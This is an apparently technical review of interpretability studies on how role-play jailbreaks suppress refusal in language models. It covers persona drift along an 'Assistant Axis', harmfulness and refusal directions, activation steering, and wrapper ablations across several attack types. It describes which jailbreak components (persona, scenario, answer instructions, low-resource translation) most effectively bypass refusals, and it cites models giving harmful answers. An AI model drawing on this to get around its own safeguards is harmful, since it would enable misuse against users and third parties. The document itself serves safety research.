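When the researchers grouped the messages by meaning, the highest projections followed requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations, edits and practical how-to advice. The lowest followed emotional disclosures, requests for a particular authorial voice, and demands that the model reflect on its own processes or describe its experiences. Practical questions may bring back the assistant character. Alternatively, practical answers may raise the projection whichever character gives them, because they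 resemble the assistant's usual output in structure and tone.

In one conversation with Qwen, the first message told the model to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the projection of its activations started far from the assistant end. The projection moved further away when the user asked about the broker's background and moved back when the user asked for explanations. After enough explanations, it returned to the assistant's range. The user's next harmful question was how to get a fake passport, and Qwen refused to answer in half of the repeated runs. These refusals suggest that the assistant had partly returned. But Qwen had kept giving unethical information while the projection moved back, and in the other half of the runs it complied even after the projection had recovered.

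This is especially a problem for studying jailbreaks, because many harmful requests ask for practical instructions. If a model playing a burglar lists the steps for breaking into a neighbour's house, its projection may be close to the assistant's, and the axis would then underestimate persona drift. A request for a violent monologue could make the axis overestimate drift, because writing in a dramatic voice may lower the projection even if the model is still playing the assistant.

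The reading does carry some information beyond the form of the request. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and a harmless question unrelated to it, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. They used 2,750 combinations of role and opening question, each followed by 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply's position was from the assistant, the higher the rate of harmful answers in the second tended to be, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The form of the harmful request cannot explain this, because the researchers took the reading before the request appeared. However, the reading accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variance in that rate.

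### The axis in other languages

Lu and colleagues derived their axis from English prompts and questions. Attackers often translate harmful requests into languages with less training data, where models refuse less reliably, so it matters whether the axis measures the same thing in those languages.

Yoo and colleagues repeated the construction in Qwen3-32B for 31 languages, using 30 roles and 50 questions translated by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They grouped the languages by share of pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of web text, as an estimate of how much training data each language has.

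| Share of web pages | Languages | Mean cosine with the English axis | Role replies that fully played the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 82.4% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | 68.4% |
| Under 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 37.9% |

The cosines ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two independent runs had a cosine of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. With that much noise, the English and Swahili estimates should have a cosine of about 0.93 if the underlying axes were identical, so noise explains little of the gap between the two languages.

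Yoo and colleagues found that fewer replies fully played their roles in languages with little data, but the relation between web share and cosine was unchanged when they included every reply. Tokenisation may partly explain the lower cosines in these languages. Qwen splits their text into more tokens, and a higher token count predicted a lower cosine even after the researchers controlled for web share. No human speakers checked the translations. Most of the detailed tests used only one model, although the main trends also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B.

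The axes do seem to share some meaning. Yoo and colleagues used a technique that finds the words a direction makes a model more likely to produce. In 30 of the 31 languages, the word that best matched the assistant end was one of five nouns, most often "recommendations" or "policies".

Chinese was the exception, and it also broke the pattern in the cosines. Although Chinese has a large share of web pages, its axis had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English axis. The Chinese axis was also the longest of the 31, so the default assistant and the played roles were further apart in Chinese than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese assistant may be defined partly by following rules, such as those on politically sensitive topics, but they could not test this without access to the training data.

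For jailbreak research, the position of the default assistant matters more than the angle between the axes. In languages with little data, the default assistant had a lower projection onto the English axis even though no prompt had assigned it a role. A low reading for a translated jailbreak is therefore evidence of persona drift only if it is also low compared with the model's default replies in the same language. Steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful assistance than steering along the English axis.

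### Distance from the assistant, evil and compliance

A character can be far from the assistant without being harmful. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with the default assistant at (10, 0), an angel at (4, 3) and a demon at (4, −3). The average of the two roles is (4, 0), so the Assistant Axis runs along the first number, and both characters have a projection of 4 on it. They differ only in the second number, so telling them apart would require a vector for a trait such as evil. In real models, Lu and colleagues found that the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

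A model can also play a role without moving away from the assistant. When the researchers kept the projection from falling below the assistant's typical value, Qwen was still willing to play the information broker, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

Compliance is a property of the answer, and researchers usually measure it by having a judge decide whether the answer fulfills the harmful request. A model can comply while its projection is close to the assistant's, as we would expect with request drift or a failed link. The closest equivalent inside the model is a contrast between refusals and harmful answers, like the one Chua and colleagues used for their reply refusal direction, but such a contrast does not identify the character that complied.

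A model does not have to play a malicious character to comply with a harmful request. Su and colleagues also fine-tuned some models to be sycophantic and others to state invented facts with confidence, then tried jailbreak prompts that suited each character. The evil versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B gave usable harmful answers in 76% and 81% of cases respectively, compared with 72% and 81% for the versions trained to invent facts and 56% and 45% for the sycophantic versions. Looking for persona drift with only the evil vector could therefore miss an equally dangerous change of character.

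## What experiment would tell the two kinds of drift apart?

A single role-play prompt can change both how the model represents the request and which character it represents itself as. If both change and the model answers, we can't tell from that prompt alone which change stopped it from refusing. To find out, an experiment has to vary the request and the character separately, holding one fixed while changing the other.

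### Crossing the request with the character

Each request is worded either plainly or so that it seems milder, and the model is told to answer either as itself or as another character. In the burglary example, the plain request is for a way to get into a neighbour's locked house without leaving a trace, and the milder one is for a way to let oneself into the house next door without disturbing anything. The other character is the retired burglar. Every request appears in all four combinations of wording and character.

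Each harmful request also needs a harmless twin, such as a question about getting into one's own locked house without damaging the door. The twin provides a baseline for the harmfulness reading and helps to interpret the persona reading. The model should answer the harmless requests in every cell, so if the persona reading also drops on these requests, the drop can't be a by-product of switching from refusal to compliance.

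Researchers should take both readings from the same run, to see whether both signals disappear on the same prompts. They should take them before the model starts its reply, so that neither reading reflects the answer itself. Zhong and Li, for example, extracted their persona directions at the last token of the prompt.

The text that assigns the character has to come before the request. A persona described after the request cannot change the activations at the last request token, so the harmfulness reading there would stay the same however much the persona affected the model's later processing.

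Chowdhury and colleagues come closest to this design. They tested matched harmful and benign requests with every combination of three wrapper components, but they did not reword the requests to seem milder or measure the model's character.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The harmfulness reading is higher for more harmful requests, and the persona reading is 10 for the default assistant and lower for other characters.

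| Request | Character | Harmfulness, harmful request | Harmfulness, harmless twin | Difference | Persona reading | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Assistant | 9 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 95% |
| Milder | Assistant | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 40% |
| Plain | Burglar | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10% |
| Milder | Burglar | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5% |

The burglar instruction lowers the harmfulness readings of the plain request and its harmless twin by 2 each. The difference between them is still 7, so the model separates harmful from harmless as well as before. Without the twin for comparison, the plain request's fall from 9 to 7 would look like request drift.

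Rewording lowers only the difference, by 4 with either character, and the burglar instruction lowers only the persona reading, by 7 with either wording. The second row fits request drift without persona drift, and the third fits the reverse.

In a real experiment, nobody knows in advance what the third row will look like. Suppose the model refuses plain harmful requests as the assistant but answers them under the burglar instruction. The explanations predict different readings for those answers:

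| Explanation | Difference in harmfulness | Persona reading |
|---|---|---|
| Request drift | 2 | 10 |
| Persona drift | 7 | 3 |
| Failed recognition-to-refusal | 7 | 10 |
| Request drift and persona drift | 2 | 3 |

A failed link is the hardest of these to establish because the evidence for it is that two readings did not change. A persona direction that measures character badly would give the same result. The researchers would therefore need to show that the direction responds when the character clearly changes, such as when a prompt makes the model claim a human name and a childhood.

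Real results may also fall in between, with an average difference of 4 and an average persona reading of 6. Such averages can come from a mix of two kinds of jailbreak. Half the prompts might have a difference of 1 and a persona reading of 9, and the other half a difference of 7 and a persona reading of 3. Plotting the two readings for each prompt would reveal the two groups.

If most prompts do lie near 4 and 6, the assistant cells can help estimate how much each change matters. Suppose the assistant refuses 60% of reworded requests with a difference of 4, while the model under the burglar instruction refuses only 10% at the same difference. The lower harmfulness reading would then account for 35 points of the 85-point drop from 95% to 10%, and the change of character or a failed link would account for the other 50. This split is approximate, because if the two changes reinforce each other,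 their shares depend on which one is counted first. Researchers also cannot directly compare how far the two readings fall, because the readings have different scales.

### Restoring one reading at a time

The readings so far are correlations. To test whether persona drift caused the compliance, researchers can keep the burglar prompt and raise the persona reading back to the assistant's usual level. Lu and colleagues developed a suitable edit called activation capping, which holds the projection along the Assistant Axis at or above a set minimum. With *v* for the axis at length one and τ for the minimum, the formula is:

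h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose the minimum is 9. At a persona reading of 3, the second factor is min(3 − 9, 0) = −6, so the edit adds 6*v* and raises the reading to 9. At a reading of 10, the factor is min(10 − 9, 0) = 0, so the edit changes nothing.

If persona drift was the cause, the edit should restore refusal while the difference in harmfulness stays at 7. The unchanged difference is evidence only if the edit could have changed the harmfulness reading. An edit that starts after the request, or at a later layer than the reading, cannot change it. The researchers should therefore edit the request tokens too and take the reading from layers after the edit.

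The model should also continue to answer the harmless twins. If it refuses them, the edit may be pushing it towards refusal in general. When Chowdhury and colleagues edited the activations to reverse the effect of a role-play scenario, refusals of benign requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 87.4 in Gemma-2-9B.

The experiment needs to count harmful answers and refusals separately, because a model that has returned to the assistant character may give neither. When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the assistant during persona-based jailbreaks, harmful answers became much rarer, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The models usually gave a harmless answer instead. For example, Llama 3.3 70B, playing an eco-extremist, recommended vandalism and cyber attacks against polluting businesses before steering. After steering, it suggested boycotts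 and reports to regulators.

The reverse test uses the milder request with the assistant. Researchers add the harmfulness direction at the request tokens to raise the harmfulness reading from 5 to 9, then check whether refusal returns while the persona reading stays at 10. The harmless twins are a poor control here, because a model that represents them as harmful should refuse them. Zhao and colleagues' task with the added question about harm works better because it distinguishes a change in represented harm from a push towards refusal.

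### Why success in one direction is weak evidence

If restoring the persona reading brings back refusal in the burglar cell, persona drift would explain it, but the edit may instead have made refusal more likely in general. The persona explanation looks stronger if raising the harmfulness reading in the same cell has no effect, although that edit may have been too weak or applied at the wrong layer.

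Applying both edits to both cells can rule out these alternatives. The refusal rates below are also invented:

| Edit | Milder request, assistant | Plain request, burglar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% |
| Raise the harmfulness reading by 4 | 94% | 14% |
| Raise the persona reading by 7 | 43% | 80% |
| Random directions of the same lengths | 41% | 11% |

This pattern is a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology for cases where one patient loses one ability but keeps another, and a second patient shows the reverse. Each edit works in one cell, so it isn't too weak, but fails in the other, so it doesn't simply cause refusal everywhere. Capping cannot provide the whole table, because it does nothing when the persona reading is already normal. So for the milder request, researchers have to add the same amount they added in the burglar cell, even though this pushes the persona reading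 above its usual range.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, report a double dissociation in Gemma-2-9B between refusing harmful requests and refusing to answer questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt contains. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features, and removed the 250 features most closely associated with each kind of refusal. Removing the harm features lowered refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusal of questions about the model at 100%. Removing the features associated with questions about the model lowered refusal of those questions to 35%, but lowered refusal of harmful requests only to 95%. Removing random features had no effect.

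The result was weaker on a second measure, in which a language model scored how far each answer complied, from 0 to 5. Removing the harm features raised the score for harmful requests by 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 1.50. The other edit raised the score for questions about the model by only 0.20, and its interval included zero. That edit had mostly turned formal refusals into evasive answers, which the first measure often didn't count as refusals. At a later layer, removing the harm features also affected questions about the model. Each of these comparisons used at most 20 prompts per category.

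Khindkar and Povarova found that the two edits took effect at different depths, which they interpret as evidence for two separate circuits. But two detectors at different depths that feed a single refusal mechanism could produce the same pattern. Similarly, a double dissociation between request and character would show that more than one cause can remove refusal, but those causes could still act through a shared mechanism.

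### Confounds and their controls

A wrapper that assigns a character usually makes the prompt longer, so the control is neutral text of the same length in the same place. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used this kind of control to test a reminder meant to stop models from seeing correlations that aren't there. An unrelated reminder of about the same length produced smaller or inconsistent changes in the activations, so length alone did not explain the effect.

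Sometimes the prompts can't be matched exactly. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the agent prompts were 3.3 to 5.1 times as long as the ordinary ones and lacked an instruction to comply that the ordinary ones included, so the comparison combined two changes. Chowdhury and colleagues had a similar problem in their main comparison, where the plain prompts for Llama and Qwen contained a system message that the wrapped prompts did not. Gemma showed the same overall pattern with no system message in either condition, so this difference can't explain Gemma's result, but it may still have affected the results for Llama and Qwen.

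Token position can also mislead, so researchers should estimate, read and edit a direction at matching positions in the same kind of text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) first read sentiment from the first 120 words of a review but steered on a prompt containing only the first 24. When the paper used the same text for both, one of its sentiment results turned out to have depended largely on the longer text.

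A direction estimated on short prompts may also mean something different in a long one. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, estimated a direction for factual accuracy in Gemma 3 27B from yes/no questions with no text before them. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and added examples of reversed answers, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. They then estimated the direction again with opposite-day prompts in the data. The new direction still reversed in some role-play conversations, but only for questions about the subject of the conversation. Readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same.

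A harmfulness direction could change its meaning in the same way and come to track what the burglar would object to. Researchers should therefore estimate it from prompts in all four cells and test it on new requests in each. Some of these requests should be about burglary, because a direction can work on general questions but fail on questions about the conversation's subject. Researchers should also check that adding the direction has the expected effect in each cell, since Lampinen and colleagues found that the same steering could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

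They also found that science-fiction stories changed the readings much less than conversations in which the model had apparently played a part. This suggests adding a condition in which the assistant writes a story about a burglar. The story would contain much of the same vocabulary without giving the model the burglar's role.

The persona direction also depends on which characters are used to compute it. In the earlier two-number illustration, the assistant was at (10, 0), the angel at (4, 3) and the demon at (4, −3). If researchers contrasted the assistant only with demons, the direction would be (10, 0) − (4, −3) = (6, 3), or about (0.89, 0.45) when scaled to length one. A harmful topic that lowered only the second number, by 5, would then lower the persona reading by about 2.2. With equal numbers of angels and demons, the direction would be (1, 0) and the topic would not affect the reading.

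The roles that Lu and colleagues used include a saboteur and a smuggler among many harmless ones. A balanced set of characters answering harmless questions reduces this problem. The experiment can also include a harmless character, such as a retired schoolteacher, who is as far from the assistant as the burglar is. If the model refuses as the schoolteacher and complies as the burglar, distance from the assistant cannot be the whole explanation.

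Comparing successful attacks with failed ones introduces a different bias, because the two groups contain different requests. Suppose a wrapper has no effect on the harmfulness reading, but the model complies only with requests whose reading is below 6. The successful attacks will still have a lower average reading, because they include only the milder requests. Comparing each request with itself across the four cells removes this bias, provided the analysis includes every request, whether or not the model complied.

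Outcome groups can also be very uneven. With one wrapper in Chowdhury and colleagues' data, Llama stopped refusing 453 requests and continued to refuse only 4. They repeated the comparison with a reference direction from separate requests and left out wrappers with very small groups. The difference in the harm signal before the reply remained, but the two groups still consisted of different requests.

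Finally, a strong edit can make the model's text incoherent, and a low rate of harmful answers may then be mistaken for safety. When Zhong and Li steered Llama, for example, the harmful response rate was only 7.0% on one standard measure, but they classified 42.2% of responses as bypassing refusal and most of the rest as incoherent.

Researchers can detect this by testing each edit at several strengths, counting incoherent answers separately, and comparing the edit with random directions of the same length. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* used at least five random directions for each condition, at every strength and on the same items. Researchers also need to check the unedited answers. In one test of Gemma by Chowdhury and colleagues, a judge marked 81.8% of the answers to benign requests as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant before any edit, and 26.0% afterwards.

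### Why a cosine near zero does not show independence

If the harmfulness and persona directions are at right angles, removing one leaves the projection onto the other unchanged at that point in the model. For two such directions *r* and *v* at length one, and an activation *x*:

r · (x − (v · x)v) = r · x

This holds because *r* · *v* is zero. But that doesn't constrain the next layer, which may combine the two readings. Suppose that layer passes the harmfulness reading on to refusal only when the persona reading is above 6. If the harmfulness reading is 9 and the persona reading is 10, the signal to refuse is 9. Removing the persona direction lowers the persona reading to zero, so the signal disappears even though the harmfulness reading is still 9.

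Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found such an effect in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They trained a second refusal direction at right angles to the usual one. In Gemma 2 2B, removing either direction weakened the other in later layers. Zhong and Li found a similar effect for character. Their compliant persona direction had a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama, yet steering along it almost eliminated refusal.

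Two readings can also depend on each other from prompt to prompt when the cosine between their directions is zero, as *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves. Its example uses points spread evenly over a sphere. On a three-dimensional sphere of radius one, the squares of the three coordinates add up to 1. If the first coordinate is 0.9, the second must lie between about −0.44 and 0.44, even though the two axes are at right angles.

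Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter test called representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer examined. They trained several refusal directions to nearly meet this standard. Removing more of them together made the model comply more often, which suggests they affected different parts of the refusal process.

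Researchers could apply the same test to harmfulness and persona by removing one direction and measuring the other through all the later layers. They would also need to measure refusal. The layer that requires a persona reading above 6 would pass the test, because removing the persona direction does not change the harmfulness reading, but whether recognising harm leads to refusal would still depend on the persona.

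## What changes inside the model during a role-play jailbreak?

Most measurements of real role-play attacks cover only the request. They track the model's harm signal through the prompt but don't show which character the model represents itself as. The study by Chowdhury and colleagues has the same gap, but unlike most, it also separates the parts of the role-play wrapper to find which ones make the model comply.

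### The harm signal from the request to the reply

Chowdhury and colleagues took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two standard collections, and placed each request and its benign counterpart in four role-play wrappers. Each wrapper set up a scenario, gave instructions for the answer and assigned a professional role (a threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, an operator in a security exercise or a historian of security breaches).

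The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. Without a wrapper, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the collection. With a wrapper, the average refusal rate was between 0% and 10.4%.

To follow the harm signal, the researchers subtracted the average activation for benign requests from the average for harmful ones, first without the wrapper and then with it. They did this over the tokens of the request and again over the assistant-start tokens, the chat-template tokens that introduce the model's reply. With *r* for the plain difference and *δ* for the wrapped difference at the same place, the retention score is:

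retention = (δ · r) / (r · r)

The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A score of 1 means the wrapped difference is as strong as the plain one along the same direction, and a score of 0 means none of the difference remains along that direction.

Suppose the plain difference is (3, 4), so that *r* · *r* is 25. If the wrapper changes the difference to (3, 2.5), the score is (9 + 10) / 25 = 0.76. If the wrapper changes it to (1, 0), the score is 3 / 25 = 0.12. In the second case, the difference has shrunk to 0.2 of its original length and turned, so its cosine with the original is 0.6. The score is the product of 0.2 and 0.6.

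The researchers considered only harmful requests that the model refused without a wrapper. They split these into requests that the model no longer refused once the wrapper was added and requests that it still refused. The table gives the ranges for the three models that had requests in both groups, averaged over the last quarter of the layers.

| Collection | Outcome with the wrapper | Retention at the request | Retention at the assistant-start tokens |
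|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Refusal reversed | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| AdvBench | Refusal retained | 0.74 to 0.83 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| HarmBench | Refusal reversed | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| HarmBench | Refusal retained | 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.35 to 0.40 |

Qwen3-14B refused none of the wrapped requests, so it had no second group. Its scores on AdvBench were 0.76 at the request and 0.07 at the assistant-start tokens.

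The model's internal difference between harmful and benign requests keeps most of its strength at the request tokens, whether or not the jailbreak works. The difference is much weaker at the assistant-start tokens, and weaker still when the jailbreak succeeds. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. The safety relay is their name for the proposed link between recognising harm and refusing, and we would expect this pattern if that link failed.

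The difference weakens mostly by shrinking. On AdvBench, the wrapped difference at the assistant-start tokens was only 17% to 29% as long as the plain difference in the three models, and the cosine between the two was 0.35 to 0.53. At the request, the wrapped difference was 88% to 99% as long as the plain one.

The same pattern appeared in three further tests. In Llama-3.1-70B, one of the wrappers raised the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench from 2.5% to 34.2%, and the newly answered requests had scores of 0.74 at the request and 0.07 before the reply. With program-generated role-play prompts, the three smaller models had scores of 0.88 to 0.94 at the request and 0.05 to 0.09 before the reply. Qwen3-14B still gave harmful answers to 91.1% of wrapped AdvBench requests when it was allowed to reason before answering. The assistant-start tokens come before that reasoning, so the score cannot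 show whether the model recognised the harm while it was reasoning.

### How well the scores support a failed link

The score at the request is high partly because of the prompt's order. The answer instructions come after the request, so they cannot affect its activations. Only the persona and the scenario could have lowered the score there.

The score also averages over every token of the request, including the words that differ between the harmful version and its benign counterpart. Because the wrapper leaves those words in place, a high score could mean only that the model still registers them, not that it still judges the whole request to be harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues do not claim to have validated what the difference represents. Zhao and colleagues' reading at the last request token is a better guide to judgement because the model has processed the full request by then.

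The low score before the reply may partly measure compliance rather than explain it. With plain prompts, the model is about to refuse the harmful request and answer the benign one. After a successful jailbreak, it is about to answer both. If activations just before the reply mainly track refusal, as Zhao and colleagues found, the difference between the activations for the two requests should shrink after any successful jailbreak, however it works.

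The requests that the model continued to refuse are more informative. The model still treats the two versions of these requests differently, yet the score at the assistant-start tokens is only 0.26 to 0.30 on AdvBench, so most of the fall from 1 happens even when the jailbreak fails. The gap between failed and successful jailbreaks is much smaller, at 0.15 to 0.21. It grows to between 0.22 and 0.45 across both collections when the researchers use one reference direction for both groups, and every confidence interval excludes zero.

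No single score separates refusal from compliance. With the historical wrapper, the 393 AdvBench requests that Llama-3.1-8B stopped refusing had an average score of 0.26. With the military wrapper, the requests it kept refusing had a lower average, 0.15, although there were only five of them.

The wrapper may also shrink the difference by changing how the model handles the benign request. When the security-exercise scenario and its instructions surrounded benign requests, a judge classed 31.4% of Llama's answers as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues could not determine whether Llama had produced harmful content or the judge had misread defensive advice. If Llama had produced harmful content, part of the lower score would come from the model handling the benign request more like the harmful one.

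For Llama and the two Qwen models, only the plain prompts included a system message describing the model as a helpful assistant. This is a further confound, because leaving the message out could cause some persona drift. Gemma had no system message in either condition and still showed the pattern, so the missing message isn't necessary for it. On AdvBench, Gemma scored 0.80 at the request and 0.11 before the reply when refusal was reversed, compared with 0.26 before the reply when refusal was retained.

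Edits to the activations give better evidence that the assistant-start tokens matter. At a single layer, and only at these tokens, the researchers added back what the wrapper had removed from the difference. With the best settings, this made Llama-3.1-8B refuse 100% of the requests again in all four wrappers and both collections. The researchers also tried the reverse edit on plain prompts, subtracting the projection onto the plain difference. Qwen2.5-7B then stopped refusing up to 96.8% of the requests it had refused before, although at that strength the edit reverses the projection rather than just deleting it.

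Chowdhury and colleagues built and tested these edits on the same requests, and they treat the results as exploratory. The effects also varied by wrapper. In Qwen3-14B, restoring the difference raised the refusal rate by 99.2 percentage points for the security exercise but by only 0.2 for the military briefing. Such repairs can also make models refuse benign requests, which limits their use as a defence.

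The edits show that activations just before the reply influence refusal. This result would be the same whether the wrapper broke the link directly or first changed the character, because a change of character would also have to affect refusal before the reply starts.

### What the persona adds to the wrapper

If role-play worked mainly by changing the character, we would expect the persona to be the most important part of the wrapper. To test which parts matter, Chowdhury and colleagues divided each wrapper into three:

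- the persona, which describes the role and the assignment
- the scenario, which introduces the request as part of a situation
- the answer instructions, which set the task, the rules and the form of the output

They ran every combination on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests, keeping the system message the same throughout, so the confound in the relay comparison does not affect this experiment. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The remaining responses were neither refusals nor harmful answers.

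| Text around the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Answer instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and answer instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and answer instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The persona, scenario and instructions each have a small effect alone and a much larger one in combination. Adding the persona raises the rate of harmful answers by 3.7 percentage points for a plain request, but by 31.2 for a request that already has a scenario. Its contribution therefore depends on the order in which we add the parts. Averaged over all six possible orders, the persona accounts for about 15 of the 66 points that the full wrapper adds, the scenario for 24 and the instructions for 27.

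With Qwen3-14B included, adding the persona to the scenario and instructions raises harmful answers by 12.4 points. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the instructions raises them by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raises them by 53.7.

The persona's effect is also the least certain of the three. The judge marked 9,302 of 58,496 responses as uncertain. In the worst case, where every "uncertain" and "neither" label is wrong in whichever way most lowers each effect, the persona's effect would be −26.5 points, while the other two would still be positive, at 9.9 and 17.9 points. Chowdhury and colleagues did not measure how often the judge was wrong.

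A prompt with no persona still obtained harmful answers to almost two thirds of the requests, so the success of a role-play prompt does not prove persona drift. The result doesn't rule out drift either, because a scenario can imply a character without naming one, and the persona text describes the assignment as well as the role. The roles may also be a weak test of drift, because professional roles such as consultant lie close to the default assistant on Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis. A threat analyst or historian might too, so the persona could help the prompt succeed with little change in the model's measured position on the axis.

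The researchers made further edits to measure how much each part influences refusal through the assistant-start tokens. They kept the prompt fixed and reversed the average change that one part had made to the activations at those tokens. Reversing the scenario's change, with the instructions present and no persona, lowered the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench by 13.2 points in Qwen3-14B, the smallest drop, and 71.7 points in Gemma, the largest. Reversing the persona's change, with the scenario and instructions present, lowered the rate by 16.1 points in Gemma and 3.7 in Llama, and had almost no effect in either Qwen model.

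The unedited answers help explain the results for the persona. These edits used only the military and security-exercise wrappers. In Gemma, adding the persona to the other two parts had raised harmful answers by 13.6 points with the military wrapper and 10.1 points with the security-exercise wrapper. In both Qwen models, it had lowered them by 4.2 to 12.4 points with these wrappers, so the edit had no increase to reverse. The average gain of 12.4 points across all four wrappers therefore includes cases in which the persona made the jailbreak less effective.

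In Llama, the researchers traced the scenario's effect to a small group of attention heads, the components of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. When they replaced the output of three heads in one layer with the output from the same prompt without the scenario, harmful answers fell by 56.2 points. Doing the same with two randomly chosen groups of heads did not reproduce this drop. Removing the persona's effect from the whole attention output changed harmful answers by only −2.3 points at one layer and +0.4 at another. Inserting the persona's effect into a prompt without it raised harmful answers by 6.2 and 9.3 points at the same layers. The persona text influences the outcome, but less than the scenario does.

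To find out what these heads respond to, the researchers compared instructions to carry out an activity with instructions to analyse it. On a small set of requests, Llama refused every version that asked how to carry out the activity, but gave harmful answers to between 53.1% and 81.2% of the versions that asked for an analysis. Replacing the heads' output on the analysis prompts with their output on the how-to prompts reduced harmful answers by 43.8 to 59.4 percentage points. However, swapping outputs between two differently worded requests for analysis also changed the rate, lowering it by 12.5 points in one case and raising it by 25.0 in the other. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the heads distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it.

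Even so, the test points to a form of request drift that the retention score could miss. The score compares a harmful request with a benign one, so it can stay high even if the model's representation of the task changes. A model might represent burglary as harmful and still treat the request as one for an analysis of burglary, which it classifies as acceptable. Its representation of the request would then have changed, but it would still be answering as the assistant.

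### Attacks that rewrite the request and attacks that surround it

Role-play is only one kind of jailbreak, and early studies suggested that different kinds had much the same effect inside the model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found that a direction computed from the model's activations on one class of jailbreak could weaken attacks from other classes. They also found that effective jailbreaks reduced the model's perception of harm, which they proposed as a possible common mechanism. In *JailbreakLens* (2024), He, Wang and colleagues reported that jailbreak prompts moved a model's activations towards those of safe prompts. They linked this shift to stronger activity in components that favour agreement and weaker activity in components that favour refusal.

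If both studies are right, request drift is the usual explanation. But the model answers most safe prompts, so a jailbreak that only prevented refusal could produce the same shift. Zhao and colleagues make this objection to several earlier studies, including Ball and colleagues' study, because the readings in those studies came from the last token before the reply.

This leaves a real disagreement about how many jailbreaks change the model's judgement of harm. Later studies that read harmfulness at the end of the request find that some do and others do not. Chua and colleagues compared three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B:

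- DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", assigns the model a persona that has no restrictions.
- PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until the target answers it.
- CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task.

The table summarises the readings at layer 27 for attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Harmfulness at the request | Refusal before the reply | Both readings during the reply |
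|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | high | low | high |
| PAIR | below zero | high | high |
| CodeAttack | close to harmless prompts | close to harmless prompts | moderate |

The DAN result resembles the role-play pattern that Chowdhury and colleagues found, in which the harmfulness reading stayed intact while refusal was suppressed. It is weaker evidence because Chua and colleagues did not put harmless requests into the same DAN prompts, and a prompt that tells the model to ignore its restrictions might produce a high harmfulness reading whatever the request. They also did not measure the persona in this comparison, so we cannot tell whether the DAN persona suppressed refusal by changing the character the model plays.

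PAIR fits request drift better, because its harmfulness reading fell below that of ordinary harmless prompts. But the model answered even though the refusal reading was high. So either a high projection onto the refusal direction at a late layer is not enough to cause refusal, or the direction, which was derived from plain prompts, measures something different in rewritten ones. Either possibility makes the refusal readings for the other two attacks less certain.

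The results for Qwen2.5-7B are also less clear. DAN and PAIR both had moderate to high readings on harmfulness and refusal in this model, with DAN closer to ordinary harmful prompts. But the same paper's layer-by-layer analysis reports a negative harmfulness reading for PAIR in both models. The two analyses use slightly different measures, which may explain the conflict. CodeAttack's readings were consistently close to those of harmless prompts in both models.

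During the reply, the harmfulness reading rose for all three attacks. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even if it did not recognise the request as harmful. They suggest that this recognition comes too late to prevent the answer, because the prompt has already committed the model to complying. The size of the rise is hard to interpret because they plotted each attack at the token where its reading was highest. The rise also does not show that the model misjudged the request, since the harmful details may first appear in the answer.

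Zhao and colleagues provide figures for three other kinds of attack. The table shows the share of successful jailbreak prompts with a positive (harmful) harmfulness reading. The last column shows the same share for harmful requests that the model answered without any attack.

| Model | Optimised suffix | Persuasion | Fixed template | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% | 93.9% |
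| Llama-3-8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 54.6% |

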